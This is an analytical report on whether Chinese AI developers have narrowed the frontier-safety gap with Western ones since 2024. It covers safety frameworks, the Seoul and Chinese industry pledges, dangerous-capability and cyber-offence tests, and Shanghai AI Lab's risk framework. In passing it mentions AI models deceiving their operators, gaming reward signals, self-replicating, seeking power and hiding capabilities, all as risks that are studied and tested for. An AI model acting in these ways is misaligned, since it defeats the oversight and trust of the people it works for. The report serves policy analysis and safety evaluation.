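# Has the frontier-safety gap between Chinese and Western AI developers narrowed since 2024?

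## What the gap was in early 2024 and what would count as narrowing

Frontier safety is the work of finding and reducing severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system. The frontier-safety gap is the difference between leading Chinese and Western developers in what they publish and do about these risks. In early 2024, a few Western developers had begun to publish rules and test results on these risks, while Chinese developers had published almost nothing. Companies on both sides have changed their practices since then, so judging whether the gap has narrowed takes some care.

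Seven Chinese companies matter most here. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 with open weights, which anyone could download, run and modify. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Zhipu, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019, makes the GLM models and now uses the name Z.ai abroad. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. MiniMax is another start-up. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and Tencent, WeChat's owner, build models alongside much larger consumer businesses.

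Shanghai AI Lab often appears in the same lists, but it is a state-backed research institute, not a company. It trains its own InternLM models and publishes a good deal of safety research. Its decisions do not bind any of the seven companies.

### Frontier safety and content safety

Content safety means stopping a model from producing illegal, offensive, discriminatory or politically forbidden text or images. In China, this includes handling requests for an article mocking a national leader. Requests for step-by-step help in producing a nerve agent fall under frontier safety.

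The two also call for different tests. The forbidden article is harmful as text, so a tester only needs to see whether the model writes it. The harm from nerve agent instructions depends on whether they work and whether they help someone more than a search engine would. Testing for that requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do. This is harder and usually needs specialists. Some frontier risks involve no bad request, such as a model deceiving its operators while doing ordinary work.

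The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, identifies a frontier risk by four features. The model must add to the danger existing tools pose. The possible harm must be very large, on the order of many deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible path from the model to the harm, and the harm must arrive quickly or be hard to reverse. The Forum's members broadly agree that three areas qualify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

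Content safety and frontier safety overlap. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in general will probably also refuse a crude question about nerve agents. Some Chinese institutions also test for both. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe evaluations at Shanghai AI Lab and two other research bodies, though they say the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. Some evaluations check for outputs that China considers harmful to its national image, and others check whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals.

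### What each side had published by early 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which severe risks it tests for, which results are unacceptable, and what it will do if it gets those results. Anthropic called its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework as a beta version. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had no frameworks in the first months of 2024 and published theirs later, so by this measure the Western side of the gap was initially just two companies.

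Testing had spread slightly further. OpenAI had brought in experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and they looked for biological misuse among other risks. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, included tests on biology, cyberattacks and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without help. In the same month, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published dangerous-capability evaluations they had tried on Gemini models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both judged that their models posed a low danger at the time. The tests were new and fairly rough, but outsiders could read about them.

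The best record of the Chinese side comes from Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and that discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China. They examined three developers that had recently described the safety work behind a new model, and found no testing for frontier risks at any of them:

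- Zhipu described how it used human feedback to train its ChatGLM models. Its definition of safety covered harmful, toxic and controversial content. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, said that he was working on "superalignment", the problem of keeping very advanced AI in line with human values, but the company had published no research on it.
- DeepSeek named alignment with human values as the ultimate objective for DeepSeek-V2. Its technical paper contained no results on any safety benchmark.
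- Shanghai AI Lab reported a new training method meant to stop InternLM2 from gaming its reward signal, without showing how it had measured success.

Alibaba and Tencent each published a report in the winter of 2023–24 that discussed frontier risks at some length, and Tencent's had a full chapter on aligning large models with human values. Zhou and colleagues knew of no earlier major report on these risks from a Chinese lab, and they mention no risk thresholds or capability tests in either company's report.

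Chinese academics were moving faster than the companies. Zhou and colleagues counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the six months to May 2024, up from an average of six a month in the previous seven months. They identified eleven leading research groups, most of them in universities. Researchers at Tianjin University, for example, had built a set of tests covering power-seeking and self-awareness in language models.

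Some industry leaders also knew the arguments. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 alongside Chinese and Western scientists. ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed it in a personal capacity. The statement listed five things that AI systems must never do: replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, assist weapons development, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive people. Chinese awareness of the risks was therefore well ahead of what the country's companies had published about their own models.

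### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

A signed promise is the weakest evidence that a developer has improved, because signing takes little effort and companies that do nothing further often face no consequences. Developers have signed two sets of pledges since early 2024: the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and a Chinese industry set that December. Promises are still worth tracking because outsiders can check what developers do against them.

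A published framework counts for more than a promise if it is specific. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-step structure that most frameworks share. The developer first names a capability that could make extreme harm possible if the model were released without extra safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. Once a model reaches that level, the developer has to decide whether its safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to release the model or continue training it. A framework that lists risks but sets no thresholds, or omits what the developer will do when a model crosses one, is not much better than a promise.

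Reported dangerous-capability evaluations show that a developer has looked for the danger. A useful report includes the version of the model, how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, and what result would have caused concern. ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is a good example of such a test. The model receives a vulnerable build of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, and the score depends on how far each attack gets, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code.

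Refusal tests are easy to confuse with these evaluations, but a developer that publishes only refusal rates hasn't shown what its model can do. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, reports both kinds of test on a Zhipu model. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks and contain no malicious wording. People who download an open-weight model can also remove its refusals entirely.

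A release decision that changed because of a test result is even stronger evidence, because the developer gives up revenue or market position. The developer might delay a model, keep its weights private, or stage the release by giving access in steps, with tests or added safeguards in between. The decision needs to be clearly linked to the test result, since companies also delay models when they are short of chips and keep weights private so they can sell access. A careful developer may have no such decision to show if none of its models has yet come near a threshold.

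Confirmation by outsiders is the strongest of the five, because developers have an interest in how their results look and independent tests can give very different results. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed that the model performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026). CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then jointly tested one area of performance in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

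Outside tests can't confirm a developer's safety results if the developer hasn't reported any. Zhipu had published no results on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI had no safety claim to check. CAISI's findings are evidence about the model, but they don't count as testing by Zhipu. Outside testers may also have interests of their own. In covering a CAISI report on DeepSeek, the AI news site The Decoder wrote that the agency "likely has its own political agenda".

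### Mistakes in reading the evidence

The easiest mistake to make with Chinese sources is probably to count content-safety work as frontier safety. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security, so a document with those words in its title may be about censorship, data protection or weapons. Chinese companies were doing some safety work by spring 2024, when they had registered at least 117 generative AI products with the authorities under a system that includes a security review, but this work did not focus on frontier risks. Zhou and colleagues describe the national standard of February 2024 that was likely to guide these reviews. It calls for companies to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and show that 96% of them comply. It also mentions deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as long-term risks, but it sets out no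 concrete measures for any of them, so a company could meet the whole standard without running any dangerous-capability evaluations.

Companies' safety work should also be assessed separately from that of research institutes. By early 2024, Shanghai AI Lab had published SALAD-Bench, a benchmark with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harms, malware and attacks on infrastructure. This is frontier-safety work, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba tested their own models for the same things. Even the lab's own report on InternLM2 gave no safety benchmark results, which suggests that developers who build a safety test don't necessarily apply it before a release. Safety research by a Chinese company may also have been done abroad. ByteDance's responsible AI team was among the eleven leading groups in the survey, but the researchers who did the work were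 based in the United States.

A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests and kept the results private for commercial or political reasons. Zhou and colleagues called the internal ethics and governance practices of Chinese companies "largely a black box". In December 2023, a senior executive at Ant Group, the financial technology company, said that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics, but nobody outside the company could verify the figure. There is good evidence that Chinese developers published no dangerous-capability evaluations in early 2024, but whether they ran any is a guess. Still, unpublished testing gives very little assurance to a user or a government deciding whether to trust a model. The same caution applies to Western companies that don't disclose everything they know.

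The last mistake is to treat an improvement as a narrower gap. Suppose one Western and one Chinese developer each release ten models a year, and we count how many of each developer's models come with a reported dangerous-capability evaluation. The figures below are invented.

| | Western developer | Chinese developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Both improve | 10 | 3 | 7 |
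| The leader falls back | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The follower catches up | 7 | 5 | 2 |

If a Western developer reports six safety items and a Chinese developer reports one, the gap is five. If they increase to ten and three, the gap grows to seven even though the Chinese developer has tripled its reporting. If the Western developer instead cuts back to four and the Chinese developer stays at one, the gap shrinks to three, but the public knows less than before. A smaller gap is good news only when it shrinks because the Chinese developer is catching up.

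Whether the gap has narrowed also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. When both developers improve in this example, the Western one goes from six times as many reports as the Chinese one to a little over three times as many, so the ratio shrinks even though the difference grows. It is safer to state each side's level before the gap, and to be suspicious of any claim about the gap that omits the levels.

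### How far Chinese models trail in capability

How much safety work to expect from a developer depends partly on how capable its models are. A model that cannot help with a cyberattack needs less testing than one that can.

Most estimates put the Chinese lag at four to nine months. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In late November 2026, Ahmed put the lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The gap may be smaller in cyber capability, which matters more for safety than general ability does. NDTV reported on a UK AISI study from the summer of 2026 that found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

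The gap looks less stable when measured in benchmark scores than in months. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, gave Kimi K3 57 points on its index and the leading model 60. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Qi's (祁, 2026) *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a column on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that by early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had revised its index in between, adding harder tasks and more private test questions. Qi notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth under the old version, so at least part of the drop came from the revision. He thinks the new tests are fairer and revealed a difference that the old ones had missed.

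A lag of this size only slightly lowers the standard for Chinese developers. Even at 14 months, the widest lag that Epoch AI recorded, the best Chinese model of May 2024 would have matched the American frontier of March 2023, and OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for biological misuse by then. By the same reasoning, it is fair to compare the testing of a leading Chinese model of December 2026 with the testing that Western developers did for their models of the previous spring and summer. Open weights are a reason to ask for more, because a developer cannot recall a model or add a filter once people have downloaded it.

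## Checking the safety pledges against what the signatories published

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments, which gave each signatory until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. None of the three had published one by December 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of domestic pledges in December 2024, but it has no deadline, no thresholds for severe risk and no rule for stopping work on a dangerous model, so outsiders have much less to check.

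### What the Seoul signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with sixteen organisations as the first signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text. It has eight clauses, and the first four matter most for frontier safety:

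- Clause I is about risk assessment. The signatory assesses the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers how well its safeguards work and, again where appropriate, what outside testers have found.
- Clause II is about thresholds. The signatory sets out the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples, and monitors how close its models have come.
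- Clause III is about safeguards. The signatory explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased model weights.
- Clause IV contains the stopping rule. The signatory continues to develop or release a model only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or release the model at all.

In the other four clauses, signatories promise to keep improving these methods, assign people and money to them, tell the public how they are applying them, and explain what part outsiders play in checking the work. Clause VII lets a company withhold details that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information, but the company should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. The exemption doesn't cover the framework itself. Every signatory promised to publish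 one by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

OpenAI's framework is a good example of how a company can fill in these clauses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares it with other companies' frameworks. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards for it even during development. Because these thresholds are public, even critics who think they are too loose can ask whether a particular model has crossed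 them.

The Seoul text still leaves companies a lot of discretion. Each company decides which risks are severe, and the text lists none, not even biological weapons. Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The clauses apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer whose models trail by half a year could argue that it has no frontier models to assess. That would be a poor excuse for not publishing a framework, because Cohere, Naver and G42 weren't at the frontier either and all three published one.

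### Which signatories published a framework

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so a lack of invitations doesn't fully explain the low number.

By 7 February 2025, twenty companies had signed the safety commitments, three of them Chinese: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that day that MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic had joined. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials updated the list the same day. Zhipu is still commonly described as the only Chinese signatory, which was correct when Singer wrote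 it on 28 January 2025.

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, and none was Chinese. METR also recorded what each framework contained, which makes it possible to compare delivery by country:

| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework | Framework has both thresholds and conditions for halting release |
|---|---|---|---|
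| United States | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Five signatories from outside China were also missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline: IBM and Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. American companies were far more likely to have published something than the nine signatories from other countries, of which only three did.

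This makes the Chinese record look a little less unusual. If the eight failures had fallen at random among all twenty signatories, the chance that they would include all three Chinese companies would be about one in twenty. Among the nine non-American signatories alone, the chance would be about one in four. Three companies are too few to show that being Chinese was the reason, though three failures out of three is still a poor record.

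The timing doesn't explain it either. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit at which their frameworks were due. That was too little time to expect them to write one from scratch, but they had another ten months before METR's count. Nvidia and Magic signed on the same day as they did, and both were on METR's list.

The evidence on Zhipu (Z.ai) conflicts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded that the company had published a framework and was implementing it (*Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2025). A month later, METR had no Zhipu framework on its list. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026, states that the company "has no published framework" and urges it to publish one. The later finding is probably right, since it is more specific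 and agrees with METR. Zhipu may have had an internal document in November, or the entry may have been a mistake. In either case, outsiders still had no framework to read sixteen months after the deadline.

The 2026 index reports the same for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, and recommends that Mistral publish a framework too. It doesn't assess MiniMax or 01.AI, so the latest evidence on those two is from December 2025. Shanghai AI Lab published a framework in July 2025, but it is not a signatory.

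### How well the published frameworks meet the clauses

A company can publish a framework and still fall well short of the pledges it signed. METR finds no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework and no conditions for halting release or development. The risks Cohere covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, so much of the document is closer to content safety than to frontier safety. Nvidia's and Naver's frameworks also lack capability thresholds.

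Only six of the twenty signatories had frameworks with thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. This is the fairest measure of which signatories had put Clauses II and IV into writing. By this measure, the gap at the end of 2025 was between a few mostly American developers and almost everyone else.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having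 the option to pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on verifiable terms.

None of this clearly breaks the Seoul commitments, which let signatories revise their approach if they explain why. But the stopping rule in Clause IV makes no exception for competition, so a company that would continue past its own threshold because a rival had done so is no longer following that rule.

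Companies may not follow the rules they publish. In November 2025, the institute listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", relying on the company's own survey answers. By July 2026, its reviewers could find no procedure at xAI that tied release decisions to whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

New laws will also make publication less informative. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A framework that the law requires is weaker evidence of a company's own willingness than one it published in 2023 or 2024.

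The two sides are slightly closer on the stopping rule, but only because the leading Western developers have retreated from it. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have made no progress on it. The Western developers are still well ahead on published frameworks.

### The December 2024 commitments

Seventeen companies endorsed China's AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the commitments and released them through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The same ministry guides the alliance, a consortium of companies and research bodies, and CAICT leads much of its work.

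Six of the seven companies that matter most here signed: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). Moonshot did not. The other eleven signatories were Baidu, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, 01.AI, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The English list in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives DeepSeek's name as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax's as "Xiyu".

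Singer finds that the Chinese text strongly resembles the Seoul commitments and sometimes uses identical wording, which he takes as good reason to think that Seoul directly inspired it. The resemblance is clearest on transparency. Seoul signatories promise to report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the Chinese signatories promise clear information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both texts also end up in much the same place on using AI to address society's greatest challenges. The differences are larger on what a company does about a dangerous model:

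| | Seoul commitments | December 2024 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which each company defines |
| Stopping rule | No development or release if safeguards can't keep risk below the thresholds | None |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By experts before each release or update, with no mention of severe threats |
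| Transparency | Capabilities, limits and suitable uses, plus progress on the commitments | Capabilities, limits and suitable uses, plus safety measures and risks |
| Safety organisation | Clear roles and enough resources | A responsible leader and a specialist team |
| Data and infrastructure | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders | Checks for data poisoning, encryption, access controls, penetration tests and incident response |
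| Open source | Nothing specific | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Document due | Safety framework by February 2025 | None |

The "risk baselines" are the closest the Chinese text comes to thresholds. Each company sets its own baseline and doesn't have to publish it, justify it or take any particular action when a model fails to meet it. The baseline could also cover something other than frontier safety, such as the share of answers that contain illegal content.

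Singer overstates the Chinese text by describing both texts as promising red-teaming "to identify severe threats". Under the Chinese testing clause, companies are to give priority to large models' understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The clause never mentions weapons or cyberattacks. Such a test would catch a model that gives wrong medical advice, but a model that gives good advice on making a pathogen could still pass.

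The sixth commitment, on frontier research, is the closest to frontier safety. Companies promise to assess risks in new areas such as AI agents and robots, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". "Uncontrollable elements" could cover loss of control, but it is listed with bias and discrimination, and companies only have to research it.

The line on open source is potentially more useful, since DeepSeek and several other signatories publish their model weights and the Seoul commitments contain nothing like it. But "appropriate" could mean anything from removing dangerous knowledge before release to attaching a licence that forbids certain uses.

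Singer suggests, plausibly, that the drafters may have left out red lines because these could have looked too restrictive at the time. The Chinese government wanted AI to support economic growth, and it was wary of appearing to overregulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

### What the Chinese signatories disclosed afterwards

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send it details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share how they evaluated risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about putting the pledges into practice.

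The results appeared in July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Eighteen companies had disclosed what they were doing, and a new website from CAICT and the AIIA summarised 43 practices under the six commitments. Five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models, so their signing adds little to frontier safety.

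Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the disclosures "relatively generic", with no detailed insight into any one company's safety practices. CAICT's own study of AI safety governance in industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), describes the disclosed practices, which include safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Frontier safety research is one of the six headings, but neither report describes a dangerous-capability evaluation by any of the companies, or a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

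The examples elsewhere in CAICT's report are probably more revealing than the count of 43. CAICT cites Alibaba to show how a company can set red lines, and Alibaba's compliance points cover personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. For frontier risks, CAICT cites OpenAI's framework, which sets limits on cyber, biological and other capabilities. Its examples of testing for deception and hidden capabilities come from Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and OpenAI.

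Chinese companies appear in the report, but for other kinds of work. Tencent has built a tool that checks AI software components for security flaws. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and model services. Ant Group's assistant has a filter that detects forbidden requests and classifies topics and emotions. This work is useful, and secure software may make a model harder to steal or hijack. But CAICT had just collected disclosures from eighteen companies and had good reason to show Chinese practice at its best, so it would presumably have included a good example of frontier testing if any of them had sent one.

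Nobody has publicly confirmed the disclosures either. CAICT's report treats testing as future work, and suggests that sandbox trials and work with third parties could help confirm that the disclosures are true and that the practices work. The 43 practices are therefore still self-reported, and CAICT's summary makes it hard to tell which company does what.

### The revised text of July 2025

The July conference also produced a revised version of the pledges, the *China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. Its sponsor was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed labs and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CAICT, a founding member, led the work on the text.

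The first five commitments stayed the same, so the revision added no thresholds or stopping rule. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI systems in "high-risk scenarios", which brings it slightly closer to frontier safety. But the revision did not define those scenarios, and it removed the reference to agents and robots and the phrase "uncontrollable elements". The new version is therefore somewhat stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue and the exchange of good practice.

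The pledge that CAICT presented does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI in such weapons.

The absence of DeepSeek's name from the revised commitments does not show that the company withdrew its original promise. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but the revised text was issued in the name of CnAISDA's members, and DeepSeek isn't one of the founding institutions. Concordia AI describes the five new companies as joining the original seventeen, which include DeepSeek, and CAICT gives only one count of signatories for the commitments, 22.

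### Groundwork for rules, or cheap signalling

Earlier AIIA pledges led to regulation, which is one reason to take the December commitments seriously. In 2019 and 2020, alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced an industry self-discipline pledge. Singer writes that this work became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He also thinks the ministry's backing gives the new pledges more weight than a similar promise would have in the West, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow the government's priorities.

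Some signs suggest that the same thing is happening again. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks. The standard covers company organisation, processes and risk control, much of the same ground as the first commitment. A pledge can also let officials find out what companies are able to do before making it compulsory.

But the precedent comes from rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which dealt with different problems from a model that helps someone build a weapon. If new rules are based on the December text, they will most easily carry over what is already in it, such as safety teams, red-teaming and data security. Their drafters would still have to add thresholds for severe risks and a stopping rule. CAICT added neither in the July 2025 revision.

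The pledge's wording and timing support reading it as signalling. Its opening describes self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community", and the companies signed seven weeks before the Paris summit, where CnAISDA made its first appearance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that the government's more immediate priority is innovation for growth. Signing also required very little of the companies, because the text has no enforcement mechanism and no frontier-safety commitment that would force a company to delay or withhold a model.

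The follow-up by CAICT that Concordia AI describes counts against the view that the pledges are only for show, because a body interested only in publicity would have had little reason to ask companies for their evaluation datasets. CAICT may want both foreign trust and useful material for later rules. On present evidence, the view that the pledges are groundwork for such rules fits general safety management fairly well. On frontier safety, the pledges look much more like signalling, because CAICT has asked companies about it and they have so far shown almost nothing in return.

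Seoul signatures should also be given limited weight, whether or not the signatory is Chinese. AI Frontiers calls global compliance "patchy" and notes that none of the Chinese signatories has fulfilled the commitments. By METR's count, five non-Chinese signatories had not published what they promised either. The difference is that the Seoul commitments can be checked, because they require a document by a set date. Anyone can therefore see that Zhipu has broken its promise to publish.

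Zhipu publicly accepted the principle of thresholds and a stopping rule when it signed in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI accepted the same principle in February 2025. We can't tell from these commitments whether any of the three companies has internal thresholds or would obey them. A published framework would show the thresholds, but only a release decision could show whether a company obeys them.

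Signing the December 2024 pledge shows only that a company accepted a general duty to have a safety team, test its models, disclose its safety measures and inform the public of possible risks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent could meet all of these commitments through content safety, data protection and ordinary cybersecurity, so their signatures don't show whether they test for frontier risks.

Moonshot signed neither set of pledges, even though its Kimi models are among the most capable in China. The missing signature is weak evidence that Moonshot takes frontier safety less seriously than its competitors do, because the companies that did sign have published little about frontier risks in response to their pledges.

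## Reading Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework and its test results

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks and a rule for suspending dangerous models, something no Chinese company had done. It also tested 18 models from other developers and found that none crossed a red line, its term for an intolerable threshold. But the framework binds no company, and the lab left its own models out of both rounds of published tests. Zhipu, the first Chinese company known to have built on the framework, did so only in November 2026.

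### How the framework works

The lab wrote the framework with Concordia AI and released it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI describes it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. The procedure has six stages:

1. Identify the risks. The lab's own web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, names four kinds: misuse by outsiders, loss of control over a model, accidents in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks that arise when society's institutions can't keep up with the technology.
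2. Set the thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome.
3. Analyse each risk in three parts. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs and the controls around it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal or the model's own hidden aims. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.
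4. Sort the model into a zone. A green model is ready for routine release with continuous monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. For a red model, the developer suspends development, release or both until it has reduced the risk enough.
5. Reduce the risk with safeguards that fit the zone.
6. Govern the process, for example by deciding who inside the company reviews the results and who answers for mistakes.

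The third stage matters because the same ability can be more dangerous in one setting than in another. A model that writes working attack code is more dangerous if anyone can run it unobserved than if the developer can see each request and close accounts.

The lab's rule for red models is slightly looser than the stopping rule in the Seoul commitments. Under the lab's wording, a developer could suspend the release but continue development, which the Seoul commitments don't allow.

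The framework is based on what the lab calls the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, presented the idea at the same conference in 2024. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, a developer that follows the principle moves up a 45° line, and one that neglects safety falls below it. The "law" is a goal and has no legal force.

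### Cyber offence from start to finish

The lab's test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven risk areas. Cyber offence is a good one to follow through the six stages because its tests are fairly concrete.

The lab first identifies two ways a model could cause harm. It could give a human attacker "uplift", meaning the person can attack faster or with less skill than they otherwise could. It could also carry out the whole attack autonomously, from scouting the target to reaching the final goal. The red line marks the outcome the lab considers unacceptable, and the yellow line marks an attack scenario that could contribute to it.

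The lab describes several settings in which attackers might work. A criminal group might use anonymous servers and buy personal data from brokers. Another attacker might control a network of more than 50 hijacked machines in different places. A state team might work from computers cut off from the internet, with a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Some attackers want cheap attacks on many targets, some are skilled enough to break into well-defended systems, and government-sponsored groups may strike several strategic targets at once.

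The lab then measures capability, starting with knowledge, which it tests with four sets of security questions, the largest of which has nearly 48,000. It tests practical skill with CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The model works on a computer loaded with hacking tools, has unrestricted internet access and can install more software. The lab assumes that the model's user knows something about hacking but isn't an expert. A separate test of autonomy requires the model to get from analysing a weakness to a working exploit by itself.

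None of the 18 models crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, so all were green. Under the framework, their developers could release them as usual and continue to monitor them.

If a model had crossed the line, its developer would have had to add safeguards and control the release. The second edition of the framework, from July 2026, suggests checking users' identities, restricting the inputs and outputs of the model's online service, and overseeing where customers use it. It relies on internal bodies such as risk committees and review boards for governance.

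### What the lab found in July 2025

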